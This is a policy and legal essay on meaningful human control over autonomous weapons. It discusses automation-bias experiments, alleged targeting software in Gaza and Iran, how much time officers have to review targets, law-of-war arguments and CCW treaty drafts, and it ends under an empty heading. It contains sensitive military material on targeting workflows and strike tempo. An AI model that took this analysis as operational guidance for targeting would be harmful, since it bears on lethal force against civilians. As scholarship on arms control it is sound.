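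People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as civilian. Bode and Watts instead report that Aegis could not determine aircraft types and that the crew misread some of its other indications. In both accounts, the crew failed to use information that the ship's computers had given them.

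The experiment's reported rate of rejecting correct AI advice, about 45% of the easier rounds for both cadets and civilians, is probably too high. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets playing five easier rounds each should have produced about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 rounds with it. The analysis contains 516, nearly all of them, which suggests that it includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, heard the AI agree and kept the same answer would count as having rejected its advice.

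The experiments did not test another form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the software gave no alert. Participants also had to answer before seeing the advice. An officer who sees a red box around a vehicle from the start never forms an independent first impression, so automation bias may be stronger in actual targeting.

### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

Several armies now use targeting decision-support systems in war. These raise the same doubts about approval, although they are not autonomous weapons. Kahn and colleagues report that Ukraine uses systems called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and provide recommendations. The most disputed example is Lavender, which the Israeli military used during the war in Gaza.

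In April 2024, +972 Magazine published allegations by unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender marked people as suspected militants, and that officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify suspected militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

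The dispute is therefore over Lavender's role and the time officers spent on each target, not over whether it exists or whether intelligence staff used it. Kahn and colleagues state that Israel used Lavender and another system, Gospel, to generate targeting recommendations, which conflicts with the official description. But they call the claim that operators had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect". Citing December 2024 reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute how the army used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders were willing to accept.

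If that is right, the crucial human decision came before any officer looked at a name. Suppose a commander accepts targets that the software rates as 80% likely to be militants. If those ratings are accurate, about 200 of every 1,000 people with exactly that score are not militants. An officer who approves them is applying the commander's policy, even without automation bias. Under the tracing condition, the focus would be on the commander who set the threshold, while the allegation of 20-second reviews concerns the officers and the pace of their work. Both problems could exist together.

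The evidence from the 2026 war against Iran concerns speed. Kahn and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report from March that US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data and uses image recognition to help identify targets. Information that used to take hours or days reportedly reached senior commanders in minutes, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. The report supports the claim that software sped up the campaign, but it doesn't show how carefully commanders reviewed strikes before approving them, since a commander who receives a file in five minutes could still study it for an hour.

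According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the 18th Airborne Corps used the same software, Maven, in an earlier American exercise and matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. At that ratio, a target that had taken 100 working hours would take one. Much of the saving may come from clerical work that nobody needs to do by hand, but some of the lost hours may also have given people a chance to notice mistakes.

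### The time left for each target

If one officer has to decide on N proposed targets an hour, the officer can spend at most 3,600/N seconds on each. The table also shows how many officers an army would need to give each target two minutes. Two minutes might be enough to check what the object is, whether it has moved, who is nearby and whether the expected harm is acceptable, but only if the information is already on the screen.

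| Proposed targets per hour | Seconds for each, with one officer | Officers needed for two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 360 | 1 |
| 30 | 120 | 1 |
| 60 | 60 | 2 |
| 180 | 20 | 6 |
| 360 | 10 | 12 |

An officer who spent 20 seconds on each target, as +972 Magazine's sources alleged, could approve 180 an hour, compared with 30 an hour at two minutes each.

Even 30 targets an hour is too many in practice, because targets do not arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and every review takes exactly two minutes, the average wait before a review begins is, by standard queueing theory, 120 × r/(2(1 − r)) seconds, where r is the share of the hour in which the officer is busy. The average wait is one minute at 15 targets an hour (r = 0.5), four minutes at 24, and nine minutes at 27. At 30, the officer has no spare time to catch up after a busy spell, so the queue tends to grow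 without limit.

A queue can lead an officer to rush, and it can also leave the information in a file out of date. While the file waits, a vehicle may drive into a village or a family may enter a building. The officer can either shorten the reviews or spend the full two minutes on information that may no longer be accurate. An army that wants careful and timely approval therefore needs enough officers that each spends part of every hour waiting, which looks inefficient on a staffing plan.

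More accurate software would help, but it could also weaken human review. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which reported that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. If software proposes 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and an alert officer catches 60 of the mistakes, the army strikes 40 wrong targets. If a better version makes only 10 mistakes, but the officer has learned to trust it and catches just 1, the army strikes 9.

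In this invented example, the better software saves many lives, but the officer now prevents only one wrongful strike in 1,000 approvals. If the enemy learned to deceive the software, its errors might return to 100 while the officer still caught only a tenth of them. The army would then strike 90 wrong targets, more than twice as many as with the original software, even though the officer had approved every strike.

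### Training, interfaces and slower attacks

Training is the most common remedy. The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, urges states to train people to understand these systems' limits and to reduce automation bias. The West Point results are encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues did not compare trained cadets with untrained ones, so they didn't measure the effect of any particular course. After the Patriot losses, the US Army gave crews slightly longer training of much the same kind. Bode and Watts consider rigorous training necessary but warn that it can't overcome every limit on what an operator can know and do in a few seconds.

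Armies could also tell operators how thoroughly they have tested a system. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while the comparable civilians hardly responded to this information. Kahn and colleagues regard the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust. However, the researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so an adviser described as well tested was no more likely to be right. The cadets were relying on the description, which is sensible if it is accurate, but a manufacturer's exaggerated test results could mislead them more than people who ignored such claims.

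Interface design can also help. After the Vincennes disaster, the US Navy spent seven years on research and changed Aegis's displays to remove obvious sources of error. Bode and Watts report that specialists still doubted whether even the best-trained crew could handle so much data under stress. Puscas had similar concerns about adding explanations to an operator's screen.

Kahn and colleagues cite a recent review which found that the most effective designs make users think critically and check the software's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. An interface could, for example, show an officer the unmarked image and ask for an identification before revealing the software's answer. This would give the officer an independent view, but it would remove some of the speed that made the software attractive. Commanders could test whether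 this works by inserting files with known mistakes and counting how many the officers reject, which would directly measure part of the tracking condition.

Limits on tempo would protect the time needed for such checks. After the 2003 shoot-downs, Patriot crews had to obtain specific authorisation from the Air Force before each engagement. Hawley judged that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for the extra step. The rule made crews less likely to shoot down friendly aircraft, but it also removed much of the defence that Patriot was there to provide.

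Armies that choose when to attack are freer to cap the number of proposals an officer receives, or to add officers when the software produces more. The cap would have to apply to the whole process, since an officer with ten minutes per file gains little if the intelligence staff had only ten seconds to check its contents. Commanders would also have to let officers refuse proposals, because an officer who must approve every target above a certain score exercises no judgement, however long the review lasts. Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures requiring personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants can cause harm even if the operator is not biased.

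## Whether the law of war already requires human control

Many lawyers oppose a new standard because they think existing law governs autonomous weapons well enough. The rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions bind whoever uses such a weapon, so in their view a separate duty of human control would either repeat those rules or forbid attacks that the rules allow. Supporters reply that the rules leave open when a person must judge a strike and how much that person must know about it.

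### The case that existing law is enough

Michael Schmitt, then chair of the international law department at the US Naval War College, set out the argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013), a reply to Human Rights Watch's call for a ban. He began by distinguishing weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy soldiers. A rifle is lawful, but shooting a civilian with it is not.

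A weapon is unlawful in itself if, for example, nobody can direct it at a specific military objective or control its effects. Few weapons fail this test. The Scud missiles Iraq used in the Gulf War of 1990–91 were very inaccurate, but an army could lawfully fire them at troops in open desert, though not at cities. By the same reasoning, Schmitt argues, an autonomous weapon that can't tell civilians from soldiers may be lawful against tanks in a remote desert, as long as its users can confine it there. Existing law already forbids a weapon designed to attack people in cities if it can't make that distinction.

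The lawfulness of all other weapons depends on the particular use, for which people are responsible. Only humans, not machines, are legal agents under IHL, Scharre told a Geneva meeting described in Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018). In *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the American law professors Anderson and Waxman (2017) add that commanders do much of the legal analysis before launch, when they consider the weapon's limitations, the expected military advantage and the likely presence of civilians. If a weapon can't assess proportionality, commanders can set it not to fire when it detects any civilian.

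Schmitt suggests a less restrictive setting. A person could set beforehand a very conservative limit on the civilian harm acceptable for destroying one tank, and let the software raise that limit if the tank belongs to a large formation. In 2013 he doubted that machines would soon assess military advantage well, so a person would have to make the basic judgement and adjust it as the war changed.

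He relies most on the rule of precautions. If a commander could feasibly send a drone first to narrow down the enemy's location, the commander may not rely on the autonomous weapon alone. The commander must also choose the available weapon that would harm civilians least without sacrificing military advantage. Suppose a missile guided by an operator and an autonomous missile could destroy the same rocket launcher, but the guided one would probably kill four civilians and the autonomous one would probably kill one. Existing law would favour the autonomous missile. If the figures were reversed, it would forbid the autonomous missile, provided the guided one worked as well and did not significantly endanger its operator.

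A rule that always required a person to choose the target would forbid the autonomous missile in both cases, and in the first case three more people would die. This is Anderson and Waxman's main objection to meaningful human control. They argue that IHL limits the effects of attacks, whereas a control requirement dictates how armies fight, regardless of the effects. They would keep the law neutral between humans and machines and judge both by the harm they cause. They want states to develop common practices gradually, and accept that a treaty may eventually follow.

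Weapon reviews are the other safeguard in this argument. Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Schmitt holds that states outside the protocol, such as the United States, must also review new weapons before using them, and review them again after any significant modification. But reviewers consider a weapon's expected use in general, so they usually can't assess proportionality, which depends on who is near a particular target. Schmitt concedes that reviews are therefore unlikely to impede autonomous weapons as a class, so protection depends mostly on the commander's decisions at the time of an attack.

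The argument refutes the claim that autonomy by itself makes a weapon unlawful. Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar who sees value in a standard of human control, agreed on this point. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Proportionality* (2015), she wrote that the crucial question is how best to regulate the weapons' use. Schmitt's case for waiting is weaker today. He called a ban premature because no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, but the ICRC now counts certain loitering munitions among the autonomous weapons in service.

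Scholars still disagree about whether the law of war already requires human control. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle of distinction, define the weapons too broadly and overlook how militaries develop and deploy them. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Kevin Jon Heller responds to critics who had called him too optimistic about the technology, and doubts that he and they will ever agree on its potential.

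### What the rules leave open

Article 36 also bases its position on IHL, but its *Key elements of meaningful human control* argues that the law guarantees human control over individual attacks only if states recognise that the control must be substantial.

The question is hard to settle because the rules are worded flexibly. An attacker must take "feasible" precautions, meaning those practically possible given the military and humanitarian circumstances. Schmitt accepts, for instance, that a commander need not send a surveillance drone if it is needed more for another operation. No rule specifies how long before a strike a person may make the judgement, or whether that person must consider the particular target or only a type of target in a certain area. Lawyers also disagree about how much one "attack" may cover.

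Governments kept this flexibility in the eleven guiding principles they agreed on in Geneva in 2019. One principle, quoted in Kakko's *Meaningful Human Control as an Exceptional Concept* (2022), calls for human-machine interaction that ensures compliance with the law but "may take various forms" at various stages of a weapon's life. Both careful programming years before a war and an operator's decision seconds before a strike could fit that wording.

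Amoroso and Tamburrini are most concerned about the period after activation. A state owes civilians a duty of care, but it can act only through its people. Once a loitering munition is searching for targets by itself, those people may be unable to influence what happens, even if the conditions that justified the launch have changed.

### A strike authorised at noon

Suppose that at noon a commander sends a loitering munition to search an abandoned industrial estate until three o'clock and destroy any rocket launcher it finds. Surveillance that morning showed no civilians, and the commander expects none. At one o'clock, shelling elsewhere drives several families into a warehouse on the estate. At two o'clock the munition finds a launcher beside the warehouse and strikes it, killing twelve civilians.

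On Schmitt's account, these deaths do not by themselves make the attack disproportionate, because the rule concerns the harm an attacker reasonably expects. In his example, an attacker who expects five civilian deaths and causes fifteen has complied if the expectation was reasonable and five deaths would not have been excessive. The commander at noon must likewise have had good reason to expect an empty estate, must have taken feasible precautions, and must cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The outline does not include enough facts to determine whether the commander complied.

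| Circumstances | Existing law, on Schmitt's reading | Effect of also requiring a human judgement close to the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Staff see the families at half past one and could call off the munition, but do nothing | Unlawful, because they had to cancel the attack | The result stays the same |
| The munition has no radio link, although an equally effective one with a link was available | Probably unlawful, because the commander could have chosen the safer weapon | The attack is unlawful even if the commander can argue that the alternative was not feasible |
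| No munition with a link was available, and the commander had good reason to expect the estate to stay empty | Probably lawful | The attack is unlawful unless the commander greatly shortens the search |

The main disagreement is about the last row. Schmitt's supporters can compare the deaths to those caused by an artillery shell that lands just after a civilian car turns the corner. Their critics can answer that a shell is in the air for about a minute, while the munition searched for two hours. The duty to cancel protects the families only if somebody is watching, because the danger has to "become apparent" to someone. A commander who can't see the estate therefore has fewer chances to break this rule than one who can. The duty to verify targets should prevent that, but it too requires only what is feasible.

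The delay also affects how a commander weighs the expected harm. Suppose families take shelter on the estate at random, on average once every 20 hours, and a strike after their arrival would kill twelve people. The chance that they arrive within two hours is 1 − e^(−2/20), or about 10%, so at noon the expected number of deaths is about 1.1. A commander might reasonably accept that figure to destroy a launcher. If the families had arrived by two o'clock, someone looking at the warehouse then would expect twelve deaths and might well refuse.

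If the munition had to strike within 15 minutes or abort, the chance of an arrival would be about 1% and the expected number of deaths about 0.15. Existing law obliges the commander to take the 10% risk into account, and a high enough risk would make the longer search unlawful. But it does not oblige anyone to look again when that isn't feasible. A new standard could require another look even then, but it would also rule out some attacks on launchers that would have harmed nobody.

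### The accountability gap

Schmitt rejects the claim that nobody would be responsible for an autonomous weapon's unlawful strikes. A programmer who builds a war crime into the software is responsible for it. An operator who releases a weapon among civilians when it can't distinguish them from soldiers commits the crime of indiscriminate attack. Commanders are responsible if they order such an attack, or if they know about it and fail to prevent it or to hold the culprits accountable.

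In all these cases, somebody is culpable. The gap that worries Amoroso and Tamburrini arises when nobody had the intent or knowledge that a war crime usually requires. At the industrial estate, a pilot who saw the families at two o'clock and fired anyway could face prosecution for causing clearly excessive harm. But the munition detected only a launcher, and neither the commander nor the programmers knew about the families, so a criminal court might have nobody to convict.

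Human Rights Watch has argued that requiring meaningful human control would avoid the accountability gap, but Crootof (2016) disagrees in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*. A well-trained and well-informed operator might use a thoroughly tested weapon, which then does something nobody foresaw. The operator was in control by most definitions but did not act wilfully. For such cases, Crootof proposes "war torts", an international liability regime that would recognise the state's fault and compensate victims.

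Anderson and Waxman also look to states for accountability. They regard criminal trials as only one way of enforcing the law of war and think enforcement works best when sanctions and other pressures penalize a whole warring party for its violations. They warn that insisting there be an individual to prosecute could block machines that would reduce the harm of war.

Kakko argues for keeping a person responsible using the example of a human and a machine that each choose correctly 99 times out of 100. Only the human can answer for the one mistake. This advantage is smaller in criminal law than it seems, because a soldier's honest mistake is often not a crime.

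Human judgement shortly before the strike would still narrow the gap. An operator who looked at the estate at two o'clock would have known about the families, and would have had to hold fire or answer for firing. The benefit depends on the operator having a clear view and enough time.

### Dignity and the Martens clause

The argument from dignity applies no matter how few mistakes a weapon makes. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), people should decide to use force only with great care and with respect for the value of human life. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that a person facing an autonomous weapon can't appeal to the shared humanity of anyone on the other side, because no human there is deciding whether to attack. Heyns (2017), a former UN special rapporteur, wrote that people have always tried to make sense of death at the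 hands of other humans or of nature. The death of someone a machine selected as a target does not fit easily into either category.

Victims of artillery and long-range missiles also have no chance to appeal to anyone. Schmitt observes that attacks beyond visual range are common and that nobody seriously calls the weapons unlawful. A defender of the dignity argument can reply that a person still decided to attack that particular aircraft or position. On this view, the objection is to the absence of such a decision, not to the victim's distance from the attacker.

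Anderson and Waxman accept that a machine's decision to kill may diminish the dignity of the person who dies, but they think dignity must at some point give way if the machine kills fewer people and causes less damage. In the example of the two missiles, insisting on a human choice would lead to three civilian deaths, and it's hard to see how this shows those civilians more respect. The dignity argument is more persuasive where the machine offers no clear gain in safety. Anderson and Waxman acknowledge that it is an open question whether machines will ever handle proportionality in cities.

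Campaigners connect the moral argument to existing law through the Martens clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. The clause says that where no treaty covers a case, people are still protected by custom, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. Additional Protocol I repeats it in updated wording. Human Rights Watch and the ICRC want weapon reviewers to apply it.

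Schmitt treats the Martens Clause as a fail-safe for gaps in the law, and notes that treaties and custom now cover far more than they did in 1899. He thinks it exceptionally unlikely that a weapon could comply with all those rules and still be unlawful under the clause. However, some of the treaties he mentions, on incendiary weapons, mines and cluster munitions, only limit what an autonomous weapon may carry. They do not determine whether a person must decide to attack, so campaigners can argue that this is the kind of gap the clause was meant to fill.

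Even if they are right, the clause provides no test for what public conscience forbids. An opinion poll might show that most people dislike autonomous weapons, but an officer could not use it to decide whether a two-hour search is too long. The clause gives states a good reason to negotiate a rule, but it is too vague for a weapon reviewer to apply consistently as a prohibition.

Crootof reports that some people conclude from the lack of opposition to meaningful human control that it already binds every state as customary law. A customary rule requires a general practice that states follow because they believe the law demands it. Governments use the phrase "meaningful human control" for very different practices, so they have not yet shown that they share a general practice.

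### Vagueness and Crootof's floor

Crootof imagines three states that all endorse meaningful human control. One requires informed human approval of each action a weapon takes, another requires only an operator who can veto its actions, and a third considers the original programming sufficient. She still finds this vagueness useful, because states can often agree on a broad principle first and decide what it means later, as they did with the right to life despite disagreeing over abortion and capital punishment. Like UNIDIR, she points out that weapons law already relies on open phrases, such as the ban on weapons that are "by nature indiscriminate". If reviewers also had to check weapons for meaningful human control, the meaning of the phrase would gradually become clearer through their decisions.

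She would limit the vagueness by requiring that any definition of meaningful human control states adopt not conflict with distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, or weaken the protection they give. This would prevent the third state from claiming that good programming excuses it from checking for civilians on the day of an attack.

Crootof worries most that a strict definition could do harm. ICRAC's conditions include full awareness of the target area and a way to call off the attack quickly. If these applied to every weapon, they would rule out many existing ones, and a commander might have to send a piloted bomber where a precision-guided munition would endanger fewer people on both sides. She would reject any definition that puts human control first "at the cost of increased risk to soldiers and civilians".

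This wording is clear when a control requirement would endanger both civilians and soldiers, but less clear when it would protect civilians and put soldiers in more danger, for example because they had to stay near the estate to watch the warehouse. If any added risk to soldiers were enough to rule out a requirement, very few requirements would remain. The floor is also incompatible with the strongest form of the dignity argument, whose supporters would have a person make the decision even if more people died as a result.

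Anderson and Waxman think the vagueness of "meaningful human control" hides disagreement. They predict that the United States would accept the phrase because it believes its weapons already meet the standard, that campaigners would read it as ruling out every truly autonomous weapon, and that other governments would endorse it while secretly developing such weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini think the "constructive ambiguity" helps bring states together, but by 2019 they were calling the requirement "little more than an empty box".

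One of Crootof's examples suggests that open wording has limits. Campaigners once argued that the ban on indiscriminate weapons already covered anti-personnel mines. The United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not inherently unlawful. The general rule did not resolve the dispute, and most states eventually banned anti-personnel mines in a separate treaty. A vague standard can get governments to negotiate, but it will change little in practice unless somebody has the authority and the information to apply it. Courts have often done this for the right to life. For new weapons, the task falls mainly to government reviewers, whose decisions other states seldom see.

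### What would settle the dispute

Published legal reviews of weapons would be the most direct evidence of whether existing law requires human control. If reviewers in several countries had rejected weapons because nobody could judge a strike close enough to the time of attack, this would support the view that the law already requires such a judgement. If they had approved weapons that search for targets for long periods without supervision, campaigners would have good evidence of a gap in the law. Governments would also need to disclose the limits on area and time in their operational rules, since reviews seldom deal with particular attacks. They could publish the legal reasoning while withholding sensor data.

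State practice would be stronger evidence of a customary rule if governments explained their reasons for it. A navy might keep a person watching its guns because it believes the law requires it, or only because it fears hitting its own aircraft. Only the first reason would help establish such a rule.

A court could also clarify the law. The UN General Assembly could ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on whether IHL requires a human judgement after activation. There is a precedent in the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, but the judges could not decide whether using such weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence. A criminal trial over a strike like the one at the industrial estate might settle even less, because the judges could acquit the commander for lack of knowledge without deciding whether anyone had to look again before two o'clock.

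Realistic trials that compare autonomous weapons with human operators in the same surroundings could test Anderson and Waxman's claim about accuracy. If the weapons performed well, the argument for requiring human control to protect civilians would be weaker. The results would not affect the belief that only a human may decide to kill. People who hold that belief would have to persuade states to write it into a treaty.

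## Treaty proposals built on human control, 2014 to 2025

States can settle by treaty what existing law leaves open, and since 2018 several groups of governments have proposed treaty texts in Geneva. Many of these texts use "meaningful human control" or a similar term, but for different purposes, and a government can accept one purpose while rejecting another.

### A ban, a duty and a shared aim

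Some drafts use the phrase to define the weapons that states would forbid. Argentina and others' *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), eleven states' proposal for a new protocol to the CCW, would prohibit autonomous weapons with functions "designed to be used to conduct attacks outside meaningful human control". It would also require each party to take measures "to ensure that meaningful human control is retained" throughout the life of any weapon with autonomous functions.

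Governments can also use the phrase to name a shared aim without settling what it means. In Argentina and others' *Roadmap Towards a New Protocol on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), ten delegations, nine of which also sponsored the draft protocol, asked the experts to recognise that meaningful human control is "context-based, dynamic, multidimensional, and situation-dependent". Almost any government could agree to that clause because, on its own, it does not require any action.

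Suppose an army owns a loitering munition with a working radio link, but a unit switches the link off to avoid detection and leaves the munition to find and attack targets without human control. A ban on weapons designed for attacks outside human control would not cover the munition, because its designers provided for control, but the duty to maintain control would apply, because the unit gave it up. If a manufacturer instead offered a munition with no means of control, a ban could stop the army from buying it, whereas a duty covering only the use of weapons would have no effect until somebody launched it.

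### The mandate proposed in 2018

Meaningful human control was at first only a topic of discussion. According to Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the expert meeting of May 2014 discussed it in thematic sessions, along with law and ethics. In 2018 the governments in Geneva disagreed over what to produce. *CCW Report, Vol. 6, No. 2*, published by the disarmament programme Reaching Critical Will, lists Austria, the African Group and the Non-Aligned Movement among the supporters of a legally binding ban. France and Germany had proposed a non-binding political declaration.

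Austria, Brazil and Chile then asked the CCW for a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Human Rights Watch (2018), which supported the proposal, the treaty would have required meaningful human control over the critical functions of LAWS. The organisation told the experts that such a requirement was "effectively the same as a prohibition on weapons that lack such control". The three states' paper's title, as UNODA lists it, refers to "Legal, Humanitarian and Ethical concerns" and does not mention control.

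A duty to maintain human control over weapons has the same effect as a ban on weapons without it only if each weapon either always allows control or never does. Campaigners at the time were thinking mainly of "fully autonomous weapons", which they described as weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, so for them the duty and the ban were equivalent. The two differ for a weapon that its users can control in some circumstances but not in others. For example, a crew may supervise a ship's gun closely in an empty sea but have almost no chance to check its targets near a busy port. A duty of control would forbid using the gun near the port but leave the gun itself legal.

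Human Rights Watch wanted at least four weeks of negotiations in 2019, but the CCW parties instead asked the experts to meet for seven days. SIPRI reports that this was cut from ten days at Russia's insistence. According to *Stepping back from the brink* (2021), the CCW parties struggle to agree on a binding duty of human control because it needs new diplomatic language and because the military value of autonomy is hard to give up while arms control in general is weak.

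### The guiding principles of 2019

The experts had more success with non-binding principles. They agreed on ten in 2018 and added one on human-machine interaction in 2019, when the CCW parties endorsed all eleven. The principles do not contain the expression "human control". One requires humans to retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Under the 2019 principle, the quality and extent of human-machine interaction should depend on factors including the operational context and the weapon's characteristics.

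The principles come closest to human control when they refer to "a responsible chain of human command and control", which describes a military hierarchy. A colonel who orders a unit to release a munition belongs to such a chain however little they know about what the munition will strike. The principles therefore ensure that somebody is accountable for an attack, but not that this person could have influenced it.

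In their 2019 report the experts went slightly further and called human judgement "essential" to ensuring that these weapons are used lawfully. They did not specify whose judgement was needed, or how long before a strike it had to be exercised. Both the United States and the campaigners could accept this wording because it could refer to either an engineer's judgement or an operator's.

The group agreed on no text about the human role in the next two years. Digital Watch reports that the chair's summary for 2020 suggested a clause under which states "shall ensure" that an operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context, partly through limits on the weapon. The clause would have created a real duty, but one that applied to the context of an operation rather than to each attack. The group did not adopt it, and in 2021 it could not agree on how to record its discussions.

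### How the two-tier approach arose

Meanwhile, support was growing for a two-tier approach, an alternative to a general ban in which states would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. This approach has more than one source. In November 2019, Stop Killer Robots published treaty elements that combined prohibitions with positive duties for all other weapons that select and engage targets. Human Rights Watch added in 2020 that a general duty of control could close unexpected loopholes in the more specific rules. The ICRC's recommendations of May 2021 similarly separated prohibitions from restrictions. Two months later, Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Areas of Alignment* (2021) urged the CCW to mandate treaty negotiations, and urged states to negotiate elsewhere if it did not.

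Governments also made their own proposals. France and Germany wanted to prohibit "fully" autonomous weapons and regulate "partially" autonomous ones, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 3* (2022). By the July 2022 session, most participating states supported a two-tier approach. SIPRI judged that the gap between states had narrowed.

Part of the agreement was superficial. Reaching Critical Will's account of that session, *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, describes the first tier as weapons that states would prohibit or would deem already unlawful under IHL. A state that deems these weapons already unlawful can support two tiers without accepting any new prohibition. The American delegation thought the two-tier approach offered the best chance of progress in the time available, but also argued that non-binding texts could develop the law.

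Earlier proposals for a general ban used "meaningful human control" to separate forbidden weapons from permitted ones, and usually forbade weapons that chose their own targets. Under the two-tier approach, armies could keep many of these weapons, but the requirement for meaningful human control would restrict which targets they attacked, where and for how long they operated, and who supervised them. A munition that hunts radars might comply on a ten-minute mission over an empty island but not on a nine-hour mission over a town.

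The wording of the proposed bans changed accordingly. In 2018 Human Rights Watch had referred to weapons that "lack" control. In March 2023, Stop Killer Robots reported that Austria, the State of Palestine and Pakistan had each proposed to prohibit autonomous weapons that *cannot* be used with meaningful human control. This ban would not cover a weapon that one army uses recklessly if another army could use it with meaningful human control. The duty in the second tier would have to cover the reckless use.

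How much the first tier forbids depends on its exact wording. Seven European states, including Finland, France and Germany, wanted to ban lethal weapons "operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" (Finland and others, 2022, quoted in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 8*). An officer who launches a munition has some control over it and belongs to a chain of command, so this ban would cover hardly any weapon that an army might want. Ireland told the experts that banning systems "beyond the pale" was a useful starting point but should not be the whole result.

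### The drafts of 2022 and 2023

Argentina and others were unusual in defining meaningful human control inside a draft treaty. Their protocol describes it as the "threshold" of human judgement and intervention necessary to maintain human agency, responsibility, proportionality and accountability. This definition does not establish where the threshold lies, but it is more specific about intervention, requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon effectively and to "deactivate, terminate, or abort" its operation.

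A government could exploit a flaw in the draft's ban. The ban applies if a weapon's functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control *and* its use does not comply with IHL or "the dictates of public conscience". Read literally, this means a weapon without human control would remain legal as long as its use complied. The sponsors may have intended two separate bans. They could also answer that using any weapon without such control offends public conscience, as Human Rights Watch argued in 2018, but then the treaty's central rule would depend on the vague language of the Martens clause.

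The roadmap from nearly the same sponsors combines a looser ban with a stricter account of control. It bans attacks outside "a responsible chain of human command and control", repeating the language of the guiding principles. But it also treats a weapon as "by definition" outside meaningful human control if the operator relies on it to select and engage targets with lethal force and nobody has identified those targets before activation. (The sentence is badly garbled, and this is its most plausible reading.) The sponsors wanted rules that would let armies use weapons with autonomy only under meaningful human control. On this definition, the second tier would exclude most munitions that find their own targets, which is close to the general ban that two tiers had seemed to replace.

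Chile and Mexico's *Elements for a Legally Binding Instrument* (2022), first presented in August 2021, says that states should preserve meaningful human control, then lists an operator's duties without using the phrase again. The operator must approve the operational context, make sure that the weapon cannot change its mission without human validation, and supervise it constantly. The operator must also "be certain" that the weapon identifies and engages targets reliably. Weapon reviewers would have to refuse authorisation if there might be any uncertainty about a weapon's performance and effects.

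No testing programme can provide that. A weapon with an independent 1% chance of error in each attack still has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 tests without an error. Taken literally, the rule would stop reviewers from approving any weapon. The ICRC's standard of a "reasonable degree of certainty" is easier to apply.

In March 2023, the United States, Britain and four partners submitted a very different text, Australia and others' *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). None of its seven articles contains "meaningful human control" or even "human judgment", the central term of American policy. Instead, the weapon's effects must be controllable to the extent that distinction and proportionality require. Commanders must intend to strike "specific or potential targets" that are military objectives, and must not authorise an attack if they have assessed the expected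 civilian harm as excessive. They must also consider feasible precautions, which may include monitoring the weapon, or using an autonomous weapon if it would protect civilians better than the alternatives.

A soldier may rely on a machine to select targets if they do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the software should perform, what else the soldier could have used, and how urgent the situation was. These are sensible questions, but they have no fixed answers, and an army under rocket fire will usually judge its situation to be urgent.

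Much of the rest of the draft concerns procedures such as testing, training, legal reviews and investigations. Lawfare treats such duties as a separate approach to a treaty, distinct from bans on certain weapons and from a positive duty such as meaningful human control. Outsiders could check more easily whether an army had trained its operators than whether those operators had exercised meaningful control. However, under its final article, the draft creates no legal obligation, and even its prohibitions only restate what its sponsors think the law already forbids.

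The table shows how the drafts differ by applying each to the same munition. The munition has no radio link, searches an empty stretch of sea for enemy warships for three hours, and destroys itself if it finds none. The entries are inferences from the drafts' wording.

| Text | Would the munition be banned outright? | Could a commander use it on this mission? |
|---|---|---|
| Roadmap of Argentina and others | Probably not, because a commander launches it and its use can comply with the law | No, because nobody identified the particular warships before activation |
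| Draft protocol of Argentina and others | Not if both conditions of the ban must hold | Probably not, because no operator can abort the attack |
| Chile and Mexico | Possibly, if "cannot be controlled by humans" covers a weapon that nobody can recall | No, because nobody can supervise it constantly |
| Finland and others | No, because it is not completely outside human control | Yes, if it meets the rules of the second tier |
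| Australia and others | No | Yes, if the commander respects distinction, proportionality and precautions |

### What the experts agreed on in 2022 and 2023

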